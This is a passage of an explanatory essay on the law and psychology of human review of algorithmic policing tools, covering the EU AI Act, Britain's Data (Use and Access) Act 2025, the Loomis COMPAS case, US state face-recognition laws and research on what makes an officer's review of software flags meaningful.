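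For the same reason, the Court barred self-learning systems that change their own criteria or weights without human involvement. It feared that nobody could find out why such a system had flagged a passenger, leaving her unable to challenge the match. The ban applies only to the preset criteria for passenger data. But the Court derived its requirements from fundamental rights that also protect drivers, so a lawyer could use the judgment to argue for a proper review of number-plate flags.

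### The AI Act and its two uses of "solely"

In the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the word "solely" refers to the evidence behind a prediction. Article 5(1)(d), which has applied since February 2025, bans using AI to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The preamble's examples of such characteristics include nationality, place of residence, number of children, debt and type of car. A police force can't make a banned prediction legal by having an officer approve it.

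The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, a detective who has a suspect's fingerprint from a burglary may use software to help assess the rest of the evidence. But the exception does not apply if the software flags a man based on his age and street and the detective then starts looking for facts, because no human assessment existed when the software made its prediction.

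Risk scores based on criminal records are harder to classify. A program that calculates a score from someone's convictions profiles that person in the ordinary legal sense. But a conviction is also an objective fact linked to a crime, though an old one. The Act can't have been meant to ban all such tools, because an annex lists tools for predicting reoffending among the high-risk systems that police may use, provided they do not rely solely on profiling. The Act doesn't specify how much else a tool has to take into account. If one old conviction is enough, the ban will cover very few systems. Place-based forecasts generally fall outside the ban because they score areas rather than people.

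The Act also covers remote biometric identification, which includes face searches on live or recorded video. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. This rule has applied to live identification since February 2025. The rule for recorded footage is in Article 26, whose duties for users of high-risk systems do not apply yet.

This rule might not have prevented Robert Williams's arrest even if it had applied in Detroit. The detective had a match and a lineup identification, so he could have said that the arrest wasn't based solely on the match. A European court could refuse to count a lineup that relies on the same resemblance as the match, but the Act doesn't require it to. Detroit's settlement is clearer because it requires independent evidence.

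### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain used to have a ban, much like the EU's, on police taking significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless the law required or authorised them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that ban with new sections of the Data Protection Act 2018. The new sections came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

The new sections treat a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The factors to consider include how far the decision results from profiling. A decision is significant if it has an adverse legal effect on someone or a similarly significant adverse effect. Police may now make significant decisions solely by machine, but they must tell the person affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making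 in a post-DUAA world* that the ICO has described the parallel change for companies as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

The old restriction remains for decisions that involve sensitive processing, which includes using biometric data to identify someone. A face match that nobody has properly reviewed therefore cannot lead to a significant decision unless the law requires or authorises that decision. The person's explicit consent would also be enough if it covered all the data used in the decision, but suspects will rarely give it.

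Police can also withhold all four safeguards where this is necessary, for example, to protect public security or to avoid prejudicing the detection or investigation of crime. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The government's guide, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, calls the permitted reasons limited. But detecting crime is a large part of police work, so the exemption could cover many of the decisions that matter most. If software put a man under covert surveillance, telling him would defeat the purpose. A person would therefore reconsider the decision without hearing from him, and he might never learn of the decision or its reconsideration.

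The law doesn't define "meaningful". Ministers may make regulations, which Parliament has to approve, declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could therefore widen or narrow the test without changing what any reviewer does. The ICO's police guidance, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, predates the new law and is under review, but it gives some indication of what the term means. Under the guidance, a token review is not enough, and someone with the authority and competence to change the decision should consider all the available input and output data.

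The same guidance states that police rarely use solely automated decisions that harm people. That may be true, but it depends on what police count as human involvement. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. A police force that counts every signature as human involvement could make the same mistake.

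More detailed advice for police may take a while. The ICO's March 2026 draft guidance covers the UK GDPR, not police work. A statutory code is also planned, and its definition of automated decision-making includes police decisions, but it will probably not take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

Under the new test, a suspect gains rights to information and to challenge the decision only if no human was meaningfully involved. This also gives police an incentive to have an officer spend just enough time at the screen to satisfy a court. The force can then avoid giving the suspect those rights, even if the officer changes nothing.

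### A risk score at sentencing

American courts have approached the question through the constitutional right to due process. In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but admitted fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison.

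The judge still cited the scores when he ruled out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision. The two sentences totaled 11 years, six of them in confinement. Loomis appealed, arguing that the company's secrecy prevented him from checking the scores, that the scores described a group when he had a right to an individual sentence, and that they took his gender into account. An expert witness testified that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin or from another state.

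In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis and allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score if other independent factors support the sentence and the score is not determinative. The sentencing judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The Supreme Court also required future reports to carry written warnings, including that the company keeps its weights secret and that the scores are based on group data.

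This test is weak because a judge can pass it by listing other reasons. The law professor Christopher Slobogin, quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, observed that a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely. Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but wanted judges to record a meaningful process of reasoning. Such a record would help an appeal court, though a judge may not know how much the score affected him.

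A judge's stated reasons may not show how much a score affected a sentence. In a hypothetical example, 200 defendants have similar crimes and records, but COMPAS rates half as high risk and half as low risk. Judges give probation to 60 of the low-rated defendants and only 20 of the high-rated ones. In every case the judge cites the seriousness of the crime and says the score was not decisive. Each sentence might survive an appeal under *Loomis*, even though the score apparently led judges to deny probation to about 40 people. The SCHUFA approach would be more likely to reveal this because it is based on what usually follows from a score. In France, a judge could break the law by citing the score as a reason in even one case.

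### Three ways to review 575 flags

The 10,000-person example can show when these laws count a decision as made by a machine alone. Suppose police will arrest each of the 575 people flagged unless an officer rejects the flag. The example leaves aside whether the arrests would be lawful on other grounds and whether the AI Act would ban the tool.

One officer approves every flag within seconds. Regulators would call this a token review, so each arrest would count as solely automated. In an EU country, such an arrest would be illegal unless a law authorised it with safeguards. In Britain, police would have to give each person the four safeguards or reconsider the decision later. The person arrested would struggle to prove that the review was token, because he sees only his own case and an officer's name on a form. The police force's logs would show that the officer approved all 575 flags, although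 about 495 of them were wrong. The Directive requires police to be able to show that they comply with its data-protection principles, so a regulator has good grounds to ask for those logs.

Another officer spends two minutes on each file, or about 19 hours in total. None of these laws sets a minimum time. If he reads something besides the score, is free to reject the flag and sometimes does, a court would probably accept that he made the decision. Two minutes may be enough to notice that the system has confused two people with the same name, but it isn't enough to read a 50-page file or telephone the hospice. With a long file, he would find it hard to meet the ICO's demand that a reviewer consider all the available data. With most other files he would probably pass, as would the Michigan supervisor who approved the choice of Williams's photograph within four minutes. The legal test only separates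 some human involvement from none, so an officer can pass it without providing meaningful oversight.

A third officer investigates every flag by questioning people and checking their answers, and she rejects most of the flags. The arrests she allows are not solely automated. But nobody looks at the 9,425 people who were not flagged, including the 20 future offenders. These laws generally don't address this, because leaving someone alone does him no harm.

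The legal position changes when being flagged by software brings a person help. If software alone chose which women's reports of violence an officer would read, a woman whose report was left out could argue that the decision to deny her protection was made by a machine alone. Spanish police avoid this problem in principle, because an officer deals with every woman who reports violence.

It also matters when the officer investigates. If police stop every flagged driver and the careful officer investigates only afterwards, the software has in effect decided whom to stop, even though she decides whom to arrest. Whether the law restricts those stops depends on whether a few minutes at the roadside significantly affect a driver. And if 500 of the 575 flags come from one heavily patrolled district, most of the people she questions will live there, however fairly she treats each of them.

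## The legal duty to make oversight effective

The rules on solely automated decisions no longer apply once an officer is meaningfully involved in the decision, but a police force can't avoid the oversight duty in the EU's AI Act by adding an officer. If the Act classes a tool as high-risk, its supplier and the police who use it must make sure that a person can actually oversee it.

The high-risk list includes tools that assess a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim, evaluate the reliability of evidence, or profile people during an investigation. It also includes remote biometric identification, such as a face search on camera footage. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that a tool's classification depends on its intended purpose, so a vendor can't make a product low-risk by requiring an officer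 to approve its output. A vendor may claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but never for a system that profiles people. If several modules together influence a decision about someone, the Commission would treat them as one system.

The number-plate software that flagged the driver near the port would probably count as profiling. Place-based forecasts seem to fall outside the list because they assess areas, not people. Many programs that summarise case files also seem to fall outside it. Yet Stoykova (2026) writes in *AI ADRIFT*, a report on a seminar of lawyers, police and data scientists in Groningen, that even these can steer investigators towards particular facts or suspects. Stoykova also warns that a tool's use can gradually become high-risk or banned without anyone noticing, and wants police to apply high-risk safeguards to tasks that look harmless.

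### What the supplier must make possible

Article 14 of the Act is mainly about design. It requires providers, the companies or public bodies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). A provider can build safeguards into the product, specify safeguards for the user to put in place, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

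The people overseeing a system must understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it goes wrong. The vendor of a risk score would presumably have to tell a court which facts the score already includes and whose data the developers used to train it. The tool might also have to warn a judge when a defendant, such as a seasonal farm worker, is unlike the people in the training data.

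They must also remain aware of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five requirements, because people can know about a bias and still have it. A vendor might try to satisfy this part of Article 14 with a written warning like the one that failed to prevent Robert Williams's arrest.

Interpreting the output correctly is a more specific skill. An examiner needs to know that a similarity score isn't a probability, and a Spanish officer needs to know how often women whom VioGén rates as low-risk report further harm.

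The overseer must be free, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. If an officer couldn't close a case without accepting the software's recommendation, the software would clearly fail this requirement. Reversing an output is harder because other people may still act on it, as the principal did with the cancelled alert in Baltimore County.

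Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene or halt the system safely, for example with a stop button. An operator of live cameras could use one after discovering that someone had loaded the wrong watchlist. A stop button is of little use after software has calculated a score for a bail file, so the power to disregard the score matters more in that case.

### What the police must do

The police are the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists their duties, which complement those of the provider.

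| | Provider | Police force |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Design the tool so that people can understand and override it | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Data | Train and test the tool on suitable data | Make sure the data it controls, such as a probe image, is relevant and representative enough |
| Faults | Monitor how the tool performs after sale | Monitor the tool in use, suspend it if it seems to present a risk, and report serious incidents |
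| Logs | Make the tool record its operation | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

A public body that builds its own tool, as Spain's Interior Ministry did with VioGén, can have both sets of duties.

The division matters because a good design can't make up for a badly organised force. Only the force can assure an officer that using the vendor's override button won't harm her career. Two officers in Detroit could see that Williams wasn't the man in the picture, but they had no authority to release him. Article 26 is aimed at that kind of failure. Neither article mentions time. A lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough minutes to read the file, though a force could reply that the Act leaves it free to organise its own staff. The articles also don't require reviewers to use the abilities that the law gives them, so an officer with training, authority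 and an override button could still approve every flag.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Police arrested Williams ten months after the face search, so if the state police had kept the logs for only six months, his lawyer could not have used them. The Act does require a period suited to the system's purpose, which should be much longer in criminal cases. Police must also document each face search of recorded footage in the case file, and regulators can ask for that record. But Article 26 doesn't give the suspect a right to the logs, and its provision on notifying him refers to the Law Enforcement Directive, which lets police delay or withhold information.

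These gaps support the University of Luxembourg's complaint that the AI Act's rules on documentation and human monitoring aren't necessarily tailored to policing and courts. Police practitioners at the Groningen seminar also found the Act poorly suited to their work. Stoykova expects that national criminal procedure will have to fill the gaps.

### Two people for one match

Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason, given in a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, is that a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person. According to the copy of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator.

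The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who defers to the first catches fewer false matches. Suppose that each of two reviewers, working alone, would accept 20 of 100 false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only four. But if the second reviewer knows which matches the first has approved, he might accept ten of those 20 without looking and judge the other ten as carefully as before. He would then accept two of those ten, so 12 false matches would get through instead of four. Even with separate review, more than four would probably get through, because a close lookalike is likely to fool both reviewers.

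The Act doesn't specify whether a second reviewer may know what the first decided, so under this rule Michigan could have argued that the supervisor's quick approval of Williams's photograph counted as a second verification.

Police may be exempt from this rule. It doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exemption has to rest on law, so a police force can't exempt itself just because it is short of staff. But a parliament could exempt every police search in the country, and police are among the main users of these systems. The exemption removes only the second verification. The force would still need a competent reviewer with the power to reject the match, and it could not base an arrest solely on the system's output.

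### Permission to search

A reviewer checks a match after the software has produced it. The Act also controls some searches before they begin, with stricter rules for live cameras than for recorded footage.

The Act bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state that wants to use these exceptions must pass its own law. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* explains that each use needs express and specific authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority, normally in advance. In an emergency, police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the recital. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights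 before using the system.

Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation in advance or within 48 hours. It can come from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to court review. Article 26 doesn't require this administrative authority to be independent, although the authority for live searches must be. If authorisation is refused, police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

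A large exception covers the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. A detective with a video of a stranger stealing watches would seem to qualify, so he wouldn't need permission for the kind of search that led police to Williams. French investigators searching for the face of a looter seen in a video probably wouldn't need it either. They would need permission later, if they knew who the suspect was and wanted to find him in other footage.

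Authorising a search is also different from reviewing a match. A judge can decide whether a search is necessary and how far it may go, but can't tell from the application for authorisation whether the software will identify the wrong person.

### What applies now

Most of this isn't yet in force. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an EU amending law that took effect six days earlier, postponed them. The table follows the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

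| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on live biometric identification by police, and the authorisation needed for exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, reworded in July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for police tools, including the two-person rule and authorisation for recorded footage | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for older public-sector systems whose design hasn't changed significantly | 2 August 2030 |

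A police force could therefore start using a risk tool in November 2027 and have until August 2030 to comply. The later deadline also matters for tools such as RisCanvi, which Catalonia has used since 2009 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. According to Stoykova, RisCanvi's designers intended it for trained teams of experts, but its results also reach judges and prosecutors who lack the context to interpret them.

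For now, the Act's general training rule is the duty to support "AI literacy". The amended duty requires organisations to take measures, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. This is a weak basis for oversight. Practitioners quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, said that oversight relies on a person with enough literacy, training and authority to notice when something may be wrong.

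The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. Companies that follow these standards can presume they comply with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were also still a draft on 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported when the draft came out that separate guidelines on complying with the rules would follow. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another delay, because the new dates don't depend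 on the standards being ready.

### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of Article 14. Police there use live facial recognition under their common-law powers and data-protection, equality and human rights law. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, issued national guidance on the technology in 2022. Under the guidance, a senior officer should authorise each deployment, and an officer on the street should decide whether to stop someone after an alert. Forces are expected to follow the guidance, but it isn't legislation, and the police authorise their own deployments.

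British courts have required more than a human check. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that a force's use of live facial recognition was unlawful, partly because its policies left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The force had also breached its equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it, but the court held that this wasn't enough to satisfy the duty and observed that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying faces.

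The Home Office consulted from December 2025 to February 2026 on a new legal framework for facial recognition and similar technologies. Among other things, it asked when police should be able to use these technologies, who should authorise their use, and whether a single body should oversee it. Officials expected legislation to take about two years. Meanwhile, the government has been expanding the use of facial recognition. In January 2026 it announced 40 more facial recognition vans, which would bring the total to 50.

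### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on police face searches, so the rules vary by state. Washington's law, in force since July 2021, is the closest to the European approach. Agencies must provide "meaningful human review" when they use face recognition for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including in criminal justice. Reviewers must be trained and have the authority to change the decision. Agencies must also test the system under operational conditions before using it for such decisions. Police can't use a match as the sole basis for probable cause.

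Massachusetts relies more on courts. Since July 2021, police there have generally needed a court order for a face search, except in an emergency or to identify a dead person. To get the order, they must show that the result is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation. This is easier than getting a search warrant, but the requirement applies even when police are trying to identify an unknown thief, which the EU's rule on recorded footage exempts.

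Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2024, limits facial recognition searches to listed crimes and requires additional, independently obtained evidence before a match can support probable cause. Detroit's settlement states more specifically that a lineup identification isn't enough. In Maryland, a court may have to decide whether a witness who picked the same lookalike as the software has supplied independent evidence.

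California's SB 524 has regulated AI-written police reports since 1 January 2026. If an officer uses AI to write all or part of an official report, the report must say so and name the program. The officer must sign a statement that he has reviewed the report and that its facts are correct. The police must keep the first AI draft as long as they keep the report, and must record who used the program and which recordings it used. The signature alone would do little, because an officer can sign without reading. The draft is more useful, because a defence lawyer who obtains it can see what the officer changed and compare it with the video. If the draft describes a threat that did not happen and the officer left it in, he will have to explain why he certified it.

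Federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It presumes that many law-enforcement uses of AI, including risk assessments of individuals and biometric identification, are "high-impact". For these uses, agencies must carry out tests and an impact assessment before deployment, monitor the system, train its operators and ensure suitable human oversight. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memorandum binds bodies such as the FBI but not city police, who make most American arrests. A later administration can replace it without Congress's approval, as the current administration did with its predecessor's memorandum.

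### Green's objection

Ben Green, one of the two researchers who ran the online experiment on risk scores and race, thinks laws of this kind rest on a mistaken assumption. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from various countries. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some emphasised that officials were free to depart from an algorithm, and some required meaningful human input. Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what any of these approaches requires, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and can't judge which is which. He also argued that all three approaches make flawed tools look safe. A government can adopt a controversial algorithm by promising that an official will check it, and then blame the official when the algorithm fails.

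He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it is appropriate for the decision at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The public would then have a chance to review this evidence and reasoning, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For example, a police force that wanted to rely on officers to catch false matches would need results showing that its officers do catch them.

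Green's first criticism is too sweeping if it means oversight never works. The call screeners in Allegheny County caught many of the software's errors, and a few of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city improved on the risk score. But his proposal only requires the agency to find out whether its own reviewers are more like those screeners or like the other judges, so it doesn't depend on oversight always failing. A fairer complaint is that the proposal demands evidence for the new system but not for existing practice, which may be worse. A police force might also struggle to produce good evidence without trying the tool first, although it could test officers on old cases whose outcomes it knows.

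Defenders of a legal duty can reply that it does more than make an algorithm seem safe. It produces training records, logs and named people with responsibilities, all of which courts and regulators can examine when something goes wrong. South Wales Police lost in court because it had breached a legal duty by failing to check its software, even though an officer reviewed every match.

For the AI Act, this reply depends heavily on who enforces it. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office, the Commission's own enforcement body, has no exclusive competence over law-enforcement systems, so enforcement will fall mainly to national authorities. These authorities can request documents, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through them. But each member state decides how far it will fine its own public bodies, so a police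 force in one country could be fined for a failure that would bring no fine in another.

The effect of this duty also depends heavily on what regulators accept as proof of compliance. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. With a checklist, a force could pass by showing that its officers had attended a course and had an override button, and Green's criticism would then apply in full. A trial would come much closer to what he proposes, because the force would have to show how many wrong matches its officers had rejected.

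## What meaningful review requires in practice

A police force can't show that its oversight works until someone has defined what a reviewer must be able to do. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have proposed conditions for meaningful review, and an officer can fail to meet them even after completing every form correctly.

### Four conditions for a reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

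| Condition | What it means | How an officer can sign without it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | She rejects the flag, but patrols have already acted on it |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, the risk and how to reduce it | Her screen shows a score but none of the facts behind it |
| Self-control | She can choose any available course of action and carry it out | She is too tired at the end of a night shift to follow the file |
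| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests | Her sergeant counts arrests, so she hopes the flag is right |

An override button gives an officer causal power only if pressing it changes something. Sterz and colleagues call choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button, "pseudo-options". An unattractive option is still real, so an officer who would have to wake her commander at 3 a.m. to cancel a raid has causal power, even if she is reluctant to use it.

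Sterz and colleagues see competence as something that helps a person meet the four conditions, so they don't list it as one. Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the context. An examiner whose approval can lead to an arrest needs to know more than one whose approval sends a patrol car down a street.

Sterz and colleagues argue that someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for the outcome. They therefore describe effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, an officer who has only a score and one minute to approve it is a poor reviewer for the same reasons that it would be unfair to blame her. People in such a position also seem to feel less involved. In a drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with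 one and saw a weaker link between their actions and the drone's crash.

Fitting intentions are the hardest condition to check from outside. A detective who reviews a face match in his own case wants to solve the case, which may make him too willing to accept the match. Boredom can also distort a reviewer's motives, and Sterz and colleagues mention people who override a system to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, suggests that more motivating and satisfying work would make good intentions more likely.

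### Time, independence and protection

Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure, independent thinking and accountability as circumstances that help or hinder a reviewer. In policing, enough time, independence and protection for reviewers who override the algorithm should also count as requirements, because they depend more on the force than on the officer. An officer with ten seconds can't read a file, however conscientious she is. She also can't assess a colleague's decision independently if his signature is already on the screen.

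Reviewers need protection because an override exposes them to blame. American judges seeking re-election more often followed recommendations to detain just before the vote, and an officer who wants a promotion may do the same. A possible model is American aviation, where pilots who report their own unintentional violations to a NASA-run system within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, although accidents and crimes are excluded. A police force could promise not to punish a reviewer whose override turns out badly if she recorded a sensible reason at the time. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a promise changes what police reviewers do.

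### Control over the whole process

Even an effective reviewer controls only one step in the process. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask when a whole system of people and machines is under human control. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but intended their account to apply more widely. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

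Tracking means that the arrangement responds to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons, both in the situation that arose and in others that could have arisen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to work perfectly because it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, but it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

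A police force can check for tracking by changing one decisive fact in a file and comparing the reviewer's decisions. Suppose one version of the file on the driver near the port shows a hospice visitor's pass and the other shows a drugs conviction. If the reviewer makes the same decision both times, the process isn't responding to the relevant facts about her.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold her responsible. Tracing can fail even when many people take part. For example, if an examiner assumes that the detective will check a match, and the detective assumes that the examiner already has, neither knows how little the other has verified.

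Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. An officer offered a job that allows 30 seconds to review each flag should therefore object before she starts. Designers shouldn't make such checks unduly difficult.

Their account is less demanding than that of Sterz and colleagues in one way, because the arrangement may respond to the reasons of designers or lawmakers without an operator approving each decision. An arrangement can meet both conditions and still pursue a bad aim. For example, a police force that deliberately used software to harass a minority could be in full control of it.

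### What a reviewer adds to 575 flags

In the 10,000-person example, the system flags 80 future offenders and 495 people who will not offend. A reviewer who rejects 5% of the flags at random changes almost nothing. A better reviewer rejects 60% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones.

| Reviewer | Share of flags rejected | Offenders still flagged | Harmless people still flagged | Precision |
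|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Rejects 5% at random | 5% | 76 | 470 | 14% |
| Rejects 53% at random | 53% | 38 | 232 | 14% |
| Clears 60% of false flags and 10% of true ones | 53% | 72 | 198 | 27% |

The last two reviewers reject the same number of flags, but only one of them improves precision. So an override rate alone doesn't measure the quality of a review. If a regulator required officers to override at least 10% of flags, the officers could comply by rejecting every tenth flag without reading the file.

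A better measure compares how reviewers treat true and false flags. Let *w* be the share of true flags that the reviewer wrongly clears, and *c* the share of false flags that she rightly clears. Then:

offenders per harmless person after review = offenders per harmless person before review × (1 − *w*) / (1 − *c*)

The better reviewer has a multiplier of 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25. Anyone who rejects flags at random has equal *w* and *c*, and so a multiplier of 1. The independent inquiry described earlier, which found something incriminating for 60% of offenders and 3% of harmless people, has a multiplier of 20. Reading a file more carefully is therefore unlikely to match what an officer can learn by going out and checking.

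At 20 minutes a file, reviewing 575 flags takes about 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks. That is about 39 minutes for each harmless person cleared, which seems a reasonable amount of time to spend if the alternative is an arrest. If the software produced a new list every month, though, the force would need more than one full-time reviewer.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the score

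One way to keep a reviewer independent is to have her write down her own view before she sees the score. Sterz and colleagues explain that a high score acts as an anchor, leading people to notice facts that fit it more than facts that don't. They cite research in which people who had to think about a case before making a final decision were partly protected from this effect but liked the system less.

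Recording a judgement before seeing a system's advice can also make reviewers less likely to accept correct advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. The extra step didn't make them slower. This suggests that recording a judgement first is more useful when a system is often wrong, as with the 575 flags, than when nearly all its alerts are correct.

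The records would also help a force find out whether its officers are deferring to the software. If Spanish officers recorded their own rating before seeing VioGén's, the Interior Ministry could count how often they changed it afterwards and in which direction, and check whether the changes were improvements.

A reviewer who receives only flagged files already knows what the system concluded. To hide this, the force would have to mix in files that the system didn't flag. Adding 575 of them at random would double the work to about 383 hours, and they would probably include only one of the 20 offenders the system missed.

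### Withholding information that could sway an examiner

The cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror helped develop linear sequential unmasking, a stricter method for forensic laboratories. An examiner first describes the trace from the crime scene without seeing the suspect's material. She may then compare the two, but the procedure limits how far she can change her original description, and she must document any changes (*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*).

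*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the method to expert decisions in general. Under LSU-E, experts see only information relevant to their task, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert who studies the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's writing. In a face search, the examiner would record which features are visible in the probe image before opening the list of candidates.

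This order is meant to prevent circular reasoning. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Justice Department's inspector general found that examiners, after seeing Mayfield's print, read some of its features into the unclear print from Madrid. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly in response to those findings.

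Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested two kinds of potentially biasing information on 149 members of the public, who compared a probe image with three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, the researchers randomly gave the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the offender, at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.2 for the candidate with the lowest score. But when they had to pick the offender, they chose the three candidates about equally often.

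In the other task, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate one of three descriptions: he had committed similar crimes, had been in prison when the crime took place, or had served in the military. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51% chose the man with the criminal past, while 26% and 23% chose the other two. The tasks also differed in the race of the faces, so they don't prove that a criminal record biases people more than a score does. But a force still has good reason to hide candidates' records from examiners. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates, but they didn't test these measures.

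Delaying irrelevant information may not reduce bias as well as removing it. In an experiment reported in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025), 308 laypeople used a risk tool to assess a fictitious offender. Irrelevant information about the case biased their final assessments just as much when they received it after using the tool as when they received it before. Critics, including Kukucka, objected that sequencing requires examiners never to see irrelevant information. Oberlader and Verschuere replied that in psychological risk assessment there is little guidance on what is relevant, so experts often use information that they shouldn't.

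Withholding information would be difficult in bail decisions, because a judge usually has to consider a defendant's convictions, which an examiner comparing faces doesn't need to know. The method also requires somebody else to control what the examiner sees, which takes staff and planning. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from the American forensic research centre CSAFE, offers laboratories a worksheet for this. The method may be harder to apply outside a laboratory. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of the research, concludes that it is still unclear how investigators could use it at crime scenes.

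### Making a second check independent

If two reviewers each miss 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If the second reviewer copies the first, they will still miss 30%, and the force will gain nothing from paying for the second review.

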